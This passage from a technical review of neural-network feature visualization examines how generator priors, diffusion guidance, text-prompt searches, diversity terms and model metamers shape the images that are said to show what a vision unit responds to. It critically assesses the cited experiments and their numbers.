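The last factor is the pixel derivative that leads to static in an unrestricted search. Multiplying it by the generator's derivative discards every pixel change that G cannot make by changing its code. From any one code, G can move the image in at most 4,096 independent directions, less than 3% of the 154,587 that exist, and most of the static lies in the other directions.

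The search also uses a small penalty that favors short codes and a clipping rule that keeps each number in the code between zero and a limit based on the values that real photographs produce. Nguyen and colleagues call the clipping a primitive prior and report that it improved the pictures substantially. They needed it because the generator wasn't trained with a distribution over codes, so many possible codes are ones that no photograph would produce.

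The search can return only an image G(z) for some z. Suppose the generator has a single latent number z and draws (z, z, z), and the unit is the earlier one that weights three pixels by 1, 1 and 0. Raising z raises the activation and brightens all three pixels together. The preferred image therefore has a bright third pixel even though the unit ignores it, and more optimization won't darken that pixel because the generator cannot draw (1, 1, 0). Likewise, if a generator can draw rows of dark bars only as radiator grilles, every preferred image for a bar unit will include at least part of a truck.

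Nguyen and colleagues report that their generator did not visualize the faces of people and other animals well, so its images for a unit that responds to faces may suggest something vaguer than what the unit encodes. The images were also worse for units in GoogLeNet and ResNet, classifiers whose designs differ from CaffeNet's, although the greater depth of those networks may also have hindered the search.

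The images also depend on the code the generator uses. Nguyen and colleagues tried generators that inverted different layers of CaffeNet. Those that inverted convolutional layers, where each number describes a small patch, usually produced the same fragment repeated across the image, while those that inverted fc6 or the layer after it produced whole, coherent objects. They suggest that with local codes the search has to adjust each patch without information about what the others will show. If so, getting a picture of one complete bird depends partly on using a code that describes the whole scene, and the absence of a complete bird may be weak evidence about the unit.

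### Altered photographs and pairs of classes

Nguyen and colleagues recognised this problem and tested whether the images show what activates the neurons or what the prior tends to produce. They trained three new networks, each with 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other 1,000 contained the same kinds of photographs after an alteration. For one network, the photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. For another, their colour channels were swapped, and for the third, they were blurred.

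The same generator then made images for the output units of all three networks. Images for units trained on ordinary photographs often showed coherent objects with realistic colours. Images for units trained on altered photographs showed objects that were cut up, wrongly coloured or washed out in their details. The generator had been trained only on normal photographs, so these oddities could not have come from its own biases. Layout, colour and sharpness can therefore come from the unit. However, the method passed this test only because the generator was able to draw cut-up and miscoloured objects.

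The other test addressed the method's odd pictures. For some classes, the method produced what Nguyen and colleagues call canonical images, such as a single, centred table lamp with its shade and base. For others, it produced blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs, or a school bus at the edge of the frame. Either the method had failed for these classes or their units did not encode a standard view.

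They chose five classes for which the original network had given odd images: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest, a kind of antelope. They moved all of each class's canonical photographs into a new class, and added altered copies to bring all ten classes up to about 1,300 images each. Then they trained a network to distinguish the 1,005 classes and made images for its output units. The units for the new canonical classes gave canonical images, including a whole bus with wheels and windows and a standing terrier. The units for the remaining photographs gave odd images much like those from the original network.

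The original photographs fit this result. Canonical views made up 2% of the photographs of school buses, 3% of tabby cats, 4% of Irish terriers, 6% of hartebeests and 18% of cups. The shares were higher in five classes that had often given canonical images, at 19% for joysticks, 29% for lipsticks, 31% for table lamps, 39% for beacons and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the odd pictures probably reflect units that learned from diverse photographs. The percentages cannot be the whole explanation, because cups and joysticks had almost the same share, but only joysticks had often given canonical images.

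The class-pair test is good evidence against one version of the generator explanation. The same generator and search procedure drew a complete bus for one bus unit but not for another, so the difference came from the units. The test also suggests that a varied set of images, with fur textures, close-ups and partial views, can fairly represent what a unit learned.

But the test changed the units' task. In the original network, every bus counted as a school bus regardless of the view, while the new network had to separate complete, well-placed buses from the others, so the view became part of the correct answer. The test shows that the method can reveal the view when a unit depends on it. It doesn't establish whether pictures can also show a particular view when the unit doesn't depend on it. The canonical classes also contained unusually few original photographs. If the school bus class began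 with about 1,300 photographs, only about 26 were canonical, and altered copies had to multiply them fiftyfold. A unit trained on so few originals might well produce an unusually uniform picture.

The test also used output units, whose correct labels the experimenters knew, and views of objects that were common in the generator's training data. A hidden unit has no such label. If a bus unit's picture includes a road, the test doesn't show whether the unit's activation depends on the road or the generator always draws one under a bus.

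In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen and colleagues chose their search settings by image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer objected to the whole approach and asked why more recognizable pictures should then count as better knowledge of the neuron. The reviewer gave the example of an auditory neuron in a grasshopper whose most preferred sounds do not occur in the insect's natural environment. An image prior that similarly excluded unnatural stimuli would produce more natural-looking images but hide the neuron's actual maximum. The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on what the researcher means by semantic scope. Excluding those sounds may be an advantage for someone who wants to know how the neuron behaves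 in its usual environment.

### Guiding a diffusion model by activation

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate an image, such a model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Zhou and colleagues add a nudge from the unit. At each step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished picture will look like, x̂₀. The method calculates how changing the current noisy image xᵢ would alter the unit's activation for that estimate, and moves the next image in the direction that raises it:

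$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here x′ is the image that the diffusion model would have produced without guidance, ζ is a step size and β sets the strength of the guidance. Zhou and colleagues prove that under mild conditions this procedure draws images according to the soft weighting formula, with the diffusion model's distribution as p(x). In their experiments, they switch off the guidance whenever the activation exceeds a cap, to avoid extreme images.

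A generator with a 4,096-number code can only make images from a subset of image space with at most 4,096 dimensions. A diffusion model that works on pixels starts from as many random numbers as the image has pixel values, so it doesn't have this limit, but it still makes some images far more often than others. Suppose it learned from photographs in which bars nearly always belong to trucks and fences, and the unit responds equally to bars in any setting. The model might be able to draw bars on plain grey, but almost every sample will show a truck or a fence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural images that matter to the model under study.

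### Searching through text prompts

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches through the input of a text-to-image model instead. Such a model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. The method adjusts those numbers directly until the resulting images activate the unit, so the final prompt need not correspond to any real words. It uses new starting noise at every step, because otherwise the search could find a prompt that works with only one noise pattern. A successful prompt can then produce any number of different images.

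Researchers can also fix part of the prompt. If it begins with "A texture of" or "A shape of", the search will tend to produce textures or shapes. Pennisi and colleagues present this as a way to examine different aspects of a classifier. It is useful for that, but it also means the experimenter decides in advance what sort of answer will appear.

Pennisi and colleagues criticize the older generator of Nguyen and colleagues for hiding a classifier's biases. When they optimized images for CaffeNet's "bee" output, the older generator produced bees, whereas their own method, DiffExplainer, produced flowers. They conclude that the classifier relies on flowers, and that the older generator keeps producing bees because it is limited to patterns in its training data. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled.

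CaffeNet may well rely on flowers, since photographs of bees often contain them. But we cannot tell from the two displays which generator is more faithful. A text-to-image model has its own associations between bees and flowers, and during the search the prompt's numbers moved closer to those for "flower". Flowers may also have been easier for the search to reach or for the generator to draw well. Comparing CaffeNet's "bee" activations for a bee on a bare table and a flower without a bee could settle the matter. Pennisi and colleagues also report that the search is unstable, with some random starting points leading to poor solutions and unclear images.

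Zhou and colleagues object that prompts are too restrictive. Whatever numbers the search chooses, it can produce only the distributions of images that some prompt produces, and a feature that responds to a particular curve or mesh may not match any of them. They prove that, for the same average activation, the best prompt's distribution departs from the generator's ordinary images at least as much as their own guided distribution does. The difference between these two departures is at least as large as the divergence between the prompt's distribution and the guided one.

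In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on 100 random features of DINOv3, the images from DiffExplainer reached an average activation of 15.34, compared with 16.20 for guided diffusion. For one feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, DiffExplainer scored higher, at 16.53 against 15.81. So prompts could activate the features strongly. But the content of DiffExplainer's images often differed from that of the top-activating photographs and of the images from other methods, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a failure of DiffExplainer. Yet the unit still responds to an image with an activation of 16.53, even if the content is unexpected. Such an image may show that the photographs covered only part of the unit's scope, or that both sets of images contain a motif that viewers missed.

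*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. It gives the language model BERT a sentence with blanks, places a set of numbers before the sentence, and adjusts those numbers until BERT fills the blanks with words that lead Stable Diffusion to draw images that strongly activate the unit. The advantage is that a person can read the resulting prompt. But the search can find only words that are in the vocabularies of both BERT and Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and Stable Diffusion must also draw something suitable from them.

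Longer prompts allow more precise combinations. For 30 classes of a classifier, Carnemolla and colleagues counted how many of 100 generated images activated the target class. Prompts with one optimized word averaged 44, and those with several averaged 75. Both figures depended on an extra training signal that pulled BERT towards the best words found so far. Without it, the averages were 24 and 12, so using several words helped only with the signal. The class name alone averaged 65. For classes that the classifier recognized by the object itself, the name did almost as well as the optimized prompt, at 86 against 88. The optimized prompt helped mostly with classes that depended on something other than the object, where it averaged 63 and the name averaged 43.

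Hidden units are harder for this method. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on the wing-like feature, the best image reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. This is only one feature, but the low activation is what one would expect if no short phrase describes the shape well.

Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion affect the explanations. They started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" when the target class was "tiger", and found that the search consistently recovered features of the correct class. This shows that the search can recover from a misleading start, but it doesn't test biases that remain throughout the search, such as missing words or a tendency to put jungle behind every tiger.

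### Starting from an image that the feature has shaped

The starting point of a search can determine which activation peak it finds. *DiG-IN* (2023), a method for studying image classifiers, uses Stable Diffusion to generate eight photographs of each of many objects, then starts optimizing from the prompt for the object with the highest average activation. If a unit responds to wheels and almost as strongly to oranges, the search will start from wheels and probably stay there. *DiG-IN* is meant to show one concept per neuron and does not claim to give a complete list.

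Szokalski and Modrzejewski study features inside Stable Diffusion, so they can amplify a feature while the model generates an image, a technique called *steering*. They use the steered image as the starting point for activation maximization. In their trials, every search that started from random noise ended in noise.

Starting the search from steered images risks circularity, because steering shows what a feature makes the model draw, which may differ from what activates the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried to choose a steering strength that gave the search a recognizable start without making the results merely reproduce it. In one of their best examples, the steered images showed vague grey-beige strokes, but the optimized images showed colourful strokes from the upper left to the lower right, whichever random seed they used. The dataset images that activated this feature had no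 object or texture in common, only a composition along the same diagonal. Another feature usually gave human figures, but one setting gave plain images that resembled the steered start and had a low activation of 1.8.

While comparing steering strengths, they also saw a house-like structure in the images for one channel. It looked meaningful until they noticed the same structure in the images for unrelated channels that used the same random seed. This was, in effect, an accidental null run. Someone who looked only at the first channel could easily have called it a house detector.

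In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthen or weaken one feature in the network's internal description of a real photograph, then use a trained decoder to turn the description back into an image. They avoid the many steps of diffusion, which they think make it less certain that the result reflects the feature. For a feature with direction w and activation a at a given patch, the edit adds (γ − 1)aw to that patch's description. Setting γ = 1 leaves the description unchanged, so the same decoder can produce an unedited picture to compare with the edited one. Much of what the decoder tends to add should appear in both.

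This comparison shows what the decoder draws when a feature changes in an existing scene, but it doesn't search for new scenes that activate the feature. The decoder must also handle descriptions that may not have come from any photograph. Gu and colleagues tested whether the edited pictures helped a vision-language model predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. For DINOv3 features on a set of bird photographs, adding the edited pictures to the top-activating images raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2%. On ImageNet, adding them lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%.

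### Changing the prior while the unit stays the same

Zhou and colleagues also ran three experiments that bear on how much the prior matters. In one, they replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They used it to make images for the same 100 DINOv3 features and compared two automatic scores of image quality.

| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
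|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion, ImageNet prior | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| Guided diffusion, faces-only prior | 0.479 | 6.74 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| MACO, a pixel-optimization method | 0.423 | 4.49 |

QualiCLIP fell by 17% and NRQM by less than 1%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the images and make the explanations worse. This is very plausible, since a generator trained only on faces should struggle with tennis courts and wire mesh. But both scores estimate how good a picture looks, without reference to any unit or to what the picture means, so a sharp, attractive face could score well even when the feature being explained is wire mesh. The table gives another reason for caution: the faces-only generator had a higher QualiCLIP score than both rival methods, though hardly anyone would choose it to interpret 100 arbitrary features.

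A change in the concepts people read from the images would be more informative. For a unit that responds to small dark discs, the faces-only prior might produce pupils, while the ImageNet prior might produce wheels or buttons. Both sets of images could be sharp and activate the unit strongly, yet suggest different labels.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of the guidance for a feature that seemed to respond to heart-like shapes. They generated 2,000 images at each of three strengths and compared each set with 2,000 unguided images using the kernel inception distance (KID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that an image classifier computes. Two independent unguided sets had a KID of 0.32. At the three strengths, the feature's average activation was 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, and the KID between guided and unguided images was 29.7, 49.5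 and 64.7. Guidance from the feature therefore made the images differ greatly from the generator's ordinary samples.

In the remaining experiment, Zhou and colleagues rewarded images both for activating the feature and for matching a detailed description of a great white shark underwater, as judged by CLIP. In the four images they present, the match with the description was 4.2, 10.1, 31.3 and 40.8, while the feature's activation was 16.8, 16.7, 17.7 and 16.1. The content changed greatly between images, but the activation hardly changed. When they replaced the description with a reference photograph and rewarded similarity to it, the images came to resemble the photograph while activation again stayed roughly constant.

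Zhou and colleagues present these results as a warning against mixing an outside goal into the interpretation of a feature. The formula shows that the added goal does the same job as a prior. If f(x) is the match with the shark description and η its weight, the images follow

$$q(x)\;\propto\;\big[p(x)\,e^{\eta f(x)}\big]\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

and the part in square brackets is simply a different prior. Even with η = 0.1, the difference between a match of 4.2 and one of 40.8 makes the second image 39 times as likely relative to the first as it was before. The prompt is explicit, so everyone can see where the sharks came from. A generator whose training data happened to contain a great many sharks would have a similar effect, and a viewer who didn't know this might attribute the sharks to the feature.

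The four images show that very different scenes can produce an activation near 16, and that something other than the unit can determine which scene is generated. Four images can't show that none of the changes between them affect the feature's activation. They may also all contain some small pattern, and the feature may be responding to that.

### Far from the prior's typical images, but still biased

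The generator's biases still matter under strong guidance, as in the guidance experiment, even if the images end up far from what the generator normally produces. Under the soft formula, no strength of guidance changes the relative probability of two images that activate the unit equally.

A small example shows that the bias can even grow. Describe each image by two numbers: how strongly it shows a cue, such as a row of dark bars, and how strongly it shows a companion, such as a truck. In the generator's images both numbers follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The unit's activation equals the strength of the cue, and the companion has no effect on it. Applying the soft formula to this prior shifts the averages to

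$$\text{cue}=\beta,\qquad \text{companion}=0.8\,\beta$$

At β = 1, the average image shows the cue one standard deviation more strongly than usual and the companion 0.8 standard deviations more strongly. At β = 5, the shifts are 5 and 4 standard deviations. Only about one in 3.5 million of the generator's ordinary images shows the cue that strongly, so the guided images are very far from typical, and a measure such as KID would be large. The companion still increases in proportion to the cue, even though the unit doesn't respond to it. If the two were uncorrelated in the prior, the companion would stay at its usual level however strong the guidance was.

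If the dark bars in a generator's training images are mostly on trucks, stronger guidance produces clearer bars and more obvious trucks. KID cannot separate these two shifts because it measures only how far the images have moved in total.

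## How searches for invariant images produce diversity

In the methods described so far, the images in a display vary because the photo collection or the generator happened to supply different ones. Some researchers instead reward the search for making images that differ, either from each other or from a reference image. They want to know how much of an image can change before the unit's activation falls. Such a search will return some variety for almost any unit, so the useful information is how much the images differ, how much activation fell as a result, and how the researcher measured the difference.

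### Stripes in any position

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, begin with an example from the brain. Complex cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. Neuroscientists describe the position of the bands by an angle, the phase. Moving the stripes by half a cycle, which swaps light and dark, changes the phase by 180°, and moving them by a full cycle brings back the original image. A standard model of such a cell compares the image with two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares both results and adds them:

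$$s(\varphi)=\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$$

The activation is the same at every phase, so the unit's invariant set contains a whole circle of images.

Because real cells are less regular, Cadena and colleagues also modelled a cell whose activation stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase but has a single highest peak. When they optimized six images for it without rewarding variety, four ended at that peak. A simple cell, which responds to the stripes at only one phase, would produce much the same images, so preferred images can't distinguish the two kinds of cell.

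Their solution is to optimize a batch of images together, by increasing

$$\sum_i s(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i \log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term rewards activation. The middle term rewards naturalness, because P(x) is the probability that a model trained on small photographs assigns to the image. The last term rewards the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Cadena and colleagues set α by looking at the results. They tried eleven values for λ, each double the one before, and kept the largest at which the average activation stayed above 80% of the maximum for the modelled cell and 90% for units in artificial networks.

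With a suitable λ, the six images spread evenly around the circle, but with a larger λ, the search began to include images that activated the cell poorly. Cadena and colleagues propose using the minimum distance at the chosen λ to measure how invariant a unit is.

### Why the mean distance cannot show coverage

It may seem more natural to reward the mean distance between all pairs of images. Take six images on the circle, and suppose that three have a phase of 0° and three a phase of 180°. From any one of them, the distances to the other five are 0°, 0°, 180°, 180° and 180°. If the six images are instead spaced 60° apart, the distances are 60°, 60°, 120°, 120° and 180°. Both lists add up to 540°, so the mean distance is 108° either way. For any even number n of images, both arrangements have a mean of

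$$\frac{n}{n-1}\times 90^\circ$$

which approaches 90° as n grows. Yet one display shows only two phases, while the other covers the whole circle. The minimum distance separates them at once, since it is 0° for the split images and 60° for the evenly spaced ones.

(Cadena and colleagues write that even spacing gives the smaller mean once there are more than four images. Measured by angle, the two arrangements tie for every even number. Measured as straight-line distance between pixel values, even spacing actually has the larger mean, though squared distances produce a tie again. Their advice to use the minimum is still right.)

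For other invariant sets, maximizing the mean pairwise distance can misrepresent the set. Suppose a unit responds equally to any brightness from 0 to 1. Six images at equal steps of brightness have a mean distance of 0.47, while three images at 0 and three at 1 have a mean distance of 0.6. A search that maximizes the mean will therefore push the images to the two extremes and leave out the middle, so a viewer could mistake a continuous range for two facets.

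A large minimum distance is good evidence of coverage only if the invariant set is small. On a sphere in ten-dimensional space, six images can all lie about 102° from each other, the largest possible minimum distance for six images, and other images on the sphere will still be 90° from all six.

### Diverse images for trained networks

Cadena and colleagues applied their search to 256 units in one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. Rewarding distance between the images at least doubled their minimum distance for every unit and increased it up to 100-fold for some, while average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. The gains were much smaller in a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the image prior and the search had produced the variety by themselves, the units in the random network should have shown it too.

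The control isn't perfect, because Cadena and colleagues measured distance by the activations in the layer before the unit. The distance measure therefore differed between the trained and random networks, and rescaling both to start at 1 doesn't make them the same. A 100-fold increase may also partly reflect a tiny starting distance, if the images optimized without a reward for distance were nearly identical.

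Their follow-up tests are more convincing than the distances because they used new images to test hypotheses suggested by the diverse ones. Some units seemed to respond to a texture, such as a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour, regardless of where the lines fell. If so, a larger image could be made in which every crop activates the unit, and this worked for a good number of these units. Other units seemed to respond to a shape in a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the image, while tolerating changes in colour and small deformations. No such larger image worked for these units, but the pixel-by-pixel average of two diverse images still activated the unit strongly.

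The same search found less variety in the early layers of ResNet-50, another classifier, and almost no units that tolerated changes of phase. Both searches used the same image prior, so the prior is unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of unit can create an invariance too. If a researcher optimizes an image for a whole channel, the search rewards the pattern at every position, so the result will be a repeated texture even if each neuron needs the pattern in only one place. One VGG-19 neuron responded to a circular pattern in the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. An image made to activate it at every position looked like a field of slanted edges, without the circle.

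Cadena and colleagues also tried their search on a small network fitted to recordings from monkeys' primary visual cortex. They found simple and complex cells but no other kind of invariance, and concluded that there are probably no other major ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small batches of images, made for a model of the cells by a search that rewarded only one kind of distance. Later work has extended the approach to mice. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons in the same brain area, and Tausani and colleagues describe an earlier paper from that project as a search for images that maximally activate a neuron but differ as much as possible in their pixels.

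### Differences that the search adds

Olah and colleagues warn that a diversity term can make images differ in unnatural ways or add unrelated things such as eyes. Ideally, images for the neuron that responds to many kinds of ball would clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls, but the diversity term doesn't ensure that.

The three-pixel unit with weights 1, 1 and 0 shows where such artefacts come from. Suppose each pixel ranges from 0 to 1. Ordinary activation maximization never changes the third pixel, because it has no effect on the activation. But a search for two images that both have an activation of 1 and are as far apart as possible will return a pair such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The third pixel goes from black to white only because the search rewards the difference. The display correctly shows that the unit tolerates both values, but it would be a mistake to conclude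 that the unit responds to the third pixel, or to the eyes.

The choice of distance measure affects which artefacts appear. In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) looked for natural-looking images whose activation lay within a chosen band. They pushed the images apart by increasing the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, and used a generator to keep them realistic. When they measured distance between the generator's codes, the images had large white spots, which they attributed to extreme values in the codes. When they measured it between CaffeNet's activations for the finished images, the images looked much more natural. Those for a volcano unit included ash clouds and lava flowing through water.

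A sum over all pairs has the same weakness as the mean. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán partly avoid it by stopping the optimization early. They push the first images apart only until all of them are inside the band, then collect more by taking small steps from there. But their numerical evidence of diversity is also a mean distance, 5.58 for the volcano unit compared with 4.82 for an earlier method. They also measured it in the same CaffeNet activations that their search had pushed apart.

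The band lets a researcher choose the level of activation. For a CaffeNet unit known to respond to faces, images with activations between 170 and 200 mostly showed human faces, while dogs' faces appeared between 260 and 300.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani and colleagues wanted a search that could eventually work on living neurons. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, begins with a reference image, usually the unit's preferred image. It then looks for an image that is as different from the reference as possible but activates the unit about equally:

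$$\text{increase } \lVert a_\kappa(x)-a_\kappa(x_{\text{ref}})\rVert \quad\text{and reduce}\quad |s(x)-s(x_{\text{ref}})|$$

Here a_κ(x) is the list of activations in a layer κ that the researcher chooses. It can also be the list of pixel values.

The search uses a generator from the same family as the one that inverted CaffeNet, again with a code of 4,096 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES draws 50 codes at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The generator turns these into images, the network processes the images, and the algorithm ranks them. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best 30% and draws again, for up to 500 rounds. A full run uses 25,000 images and takes about two minutes on an artificial network. Showing that many images to a biological neuron at four per second would take about an hour and three-quarters.

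The ranking has to combine two objectives that often conflict. One image beats another outright if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one of them. The images that no other image beats form the first *Pareto front*. The algorithm sets them aside, finds the next front among the remaining images, and so on. Within a front, images with activations closer to the reference rank higher. The numbers in this example are invented:

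| Image | Distance from reference | Loss of activation | Front | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 250 | 40% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| D | 190 | 30% | 2 | 4 |

Image A beats D on both objectives. Image C hardly activates the unit, but it is the farthest from the reference, so it still ranks above D.

Tausani and colleagues prefer this ranking to a weighted sum because it needs no λ. But there is still a trade-off, which now depends on the rule that puts activation first within each front, and on which single image they choose to analyse from each run's final front.

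They tested the method on 77 output units of a ResNet-50 that had been trained on deliberately misleading images to make it more robust, with ten runs per unit. Using pixel distance, the search reached a mean distance of 271 from the preferred image, while activation fell by 34% on average. Each image in this experiment has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance, from all black to all white, is √150,528, or about 388. Two photographs from the same category are about 142 apart on average. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the preferred image changed it less than the search did, and the most extreme of these changes reduced activation much more.

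The search needed both objectives. When it only preserved activation, the images stayed about as far from the preferred image as the random starting images were. When it only increased distance, activation stayed near its low starting level. This second search is close to a null run because the unit has no influence on it.

### Far from the reference but close to each other

Stretch-and-Squeeze rewards distance from one reference image, so the results of different runs may not differ from each other. If the reference for the complex cell has a phase of 0°, the farthest image on the circle has a phase of 180°, and ten successful runs would all produce that image.

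Something similar seems to have happened with pixel distance. The invariant images were nearly twice as far from the preferred image as two photographs of the same category are from each other. But two invariant images for the same unit were only 1.03 times as far apart as such photographs, and 0.69 times as far apart in an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. This is probably because almost every image has a single farthest image in pixel space, with each colour value at the extreme farther from its original value. Separate searches for the same unit therefore tend to move towards the same image.

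The invariant images varied more when the search used distance in a middle layer. Measured in that layer, they were 1.66 times as far apart as photographs of the same category in the hardened network and 1.24 times as far apart in the ordinary one.

### How the chosen distance determines the kind of variety

Changing every colour value in an image from 0.2 to 0.9 gives a pixel distance of 0.7 × 388, or about 272. Changing a tenth of the image gives at most √0.1 × 388, or about 123. In a search that rewards pixel distance, changing the lighting therefore scores far higher than redrawing a cup's handle. Tausani and colleagues found that such a search mainly changed brightness and contrast, with some changes in size.

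The search that rewarded distance in a middle layer produced images that differed mainly in texture and colour. In images from the deep-layer search, the object tended to appear from another viewpoint or several times. All three searches used the same 77 units and generator. A simple classifier was trained on the pixels of 2,310 of these images to identify which distance the search had used. It was right more than 80% of the time for the hardened network and almost always for the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

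Tausani and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that networks build up invariance in stages, from lighting through texture to pose. They may be right, but the results would look much the same if an output unit tolerated all of these changes and each search produced the kind of change that its distance measure rewarded. Someone who saw only the pixel-based images would conclude that the cup unit ignores lighting, and someone who saw only the deep-layer images would conclude that it ignores viewpoint. Both could be right, but they couldn't tell which change the unit tolerates more, because distances in different layers have different scales.

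The pattern also depends on the network's design. In vision transformers, which combine information from the whole image at every layer, the middle-layer and deep-layer searches gave very similar images.

### "Unbiased", with a strong prior

Tausani and colleagues call their method unbiased, which is fair compared with rotating or shifting an image, because the researcher doesn't decide in advance which changes to test. But they also describe their generator as a powerful prior. Preferred images for ordinarily trained networks usually contain fine, static-like patterns. The Stretch-and-Squeeze images for such a network didn't, and Tausani and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator "strongly regularizes" the search towards natural images.

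The missing images belong to the invariant set. An unrestricted search can usually find an image of static that activates the unit more than the reference does. If that image is gradually faded to a plain grey that barely activates the unit, the activation must at some point equal that of the reference. A search over all possible images could return this partly faded static, but a search through the generator's codes can't.

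The researchers chose an older generator because diffusion models and other large image generators impose even stronger priors and might add photorealistic details that units in early and middle layers don't encode. That is a sensible reason, but the older generator still limits which images can show a change.

### Whether a 34% drop counts as invariance

The definition of an invariant set allows a small tolerance, and a third of the activation is not small. Cadena and colleagues allowed a 10% drop for units in artificial networks. A simple cell whose activation falls with the cosine of the phase is clearly sensitive to the position of the stripes. Yet with a tolerance of 34%, its "invariant" images would extend 49° to either side of the preferred phase and cover more than a quarter of the circle. With a tolerance of 10%, they would extend 26° to either side.

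Tausani and colleagues reasonably argue that a preferred image sets an unusually high standard, and they compared the results with photographs instead. They ended a run early if at least 90% of the current images activated the unit as strongly as the best of about 1.2 million photographs. About 63% of the pixel-distance runs on the hardened network never met that condition, but the images from those runs still averaged 85% of the best photograph's activation.

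Across all versions of the experiment, most invariant images activated the target unit strongly enough to rank within the top 0.1% of photographs. That is about 1,200 photographs, roughly as many as ImageNet has in any one category, so an image in this range activates the cup unit about as strongly as a photograph of a cup does.

The percentage also depends on an arbitrary zero. A classifier's raw outputs can be negative, and adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the classification. A drop from 20 to 13.2 is 34%, but if every output were 10 higher, the same drop would be from 30 to 23.2, or 23%.

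The better evidence for invariance comes from a smaller experiment, in which Tausani and colleagues used strongly activating photographs as references for 12 output units. The search kept activation at about the same level and still reached a mean pixel distance of 282. The result with preferred images as references supports a looser claim, that very different images can keep a unit's activation within the range typical of its own category.

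### Metamers match a whole layer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used no image prior because they wanted to compare a network's invariances with people's, and a prior that makes images look natural could hide the differences. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a particular photograph across a whole stage of a network. To make one, they started from white noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations matched. They accepted a result only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of random pairs of images match each other, and the network assigned it to the same category as the photograph.

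Matching a whole stage is much stricter than matching one unit. The deep layer that Tausani and colleagues used has 25,088 units. If these were linear and independent, matching all of them would leave 125,440 of the 150,528 pixel dimensions free, while matching one would leave 150,527. In the networks that Feather and colleagues studied, later units receive their information only through the matched stage, so a perfect metamer belongs to the invariant set of every later unit.

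The metamer search doesn't reward distance, so any variety comes from the starting noise. Suppose the reference for the three-pixel unit is (1, 0, 0), with an activation of 1, and the search starts from the noise (0.2, 0.4, 0.7), with an activation of 0.6. Following the derivative, the search raises the first two pixels equally until the image is (0.4, 0.6, 0.7) and its activation matches the reference's. The third pixel keeps its starting value, so another random start would leave a different value there.

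People often can't recognize metamers from late stages, many of which look like noise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes such results to peculiarities of a network's training images and architecture. These explain why the network tolerates the images, but the starting noise helps explain why they look like noise. Feather and colleagues started from white noise to sample broadly without favouring any object, though they acknowledge that the search may not sample the possible metamers evenly. The noise therefore partly shapes how the metamers look, as an image prior would. When they added a penalty for roughness, metamers of an ordinary network became easier to recognize.

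Tausani and colleagues made both kinds of image from the same 120 photographs and measured how far each was from its photograph. For the hardened ResNet-50, the mean distances were:

| Where distance is measured | Metamers | Two photographs of one category | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.8 | 142 | 282 |
| Middle layer | 6.2 | 201 | 372 |
| Deep layer | 8.3 | 239 | 406 |

They conclude that metamers explore a much narrower neighbourhood of the photograph. But each row measures distance in the layer that the metamer search tried to match and Stretch-and-Squeeze tried to change, so a large gap was guaranteed. In pixels, a deep-layer metamer that looks like noise can be very far from its photograph. In the ordinary network's deep layer, metamers and their photographs were almost as far apart as two photographs of the same category (357 compared with 385), which suggests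 that the matching there was poor.

### The edge of a unit's tolerance

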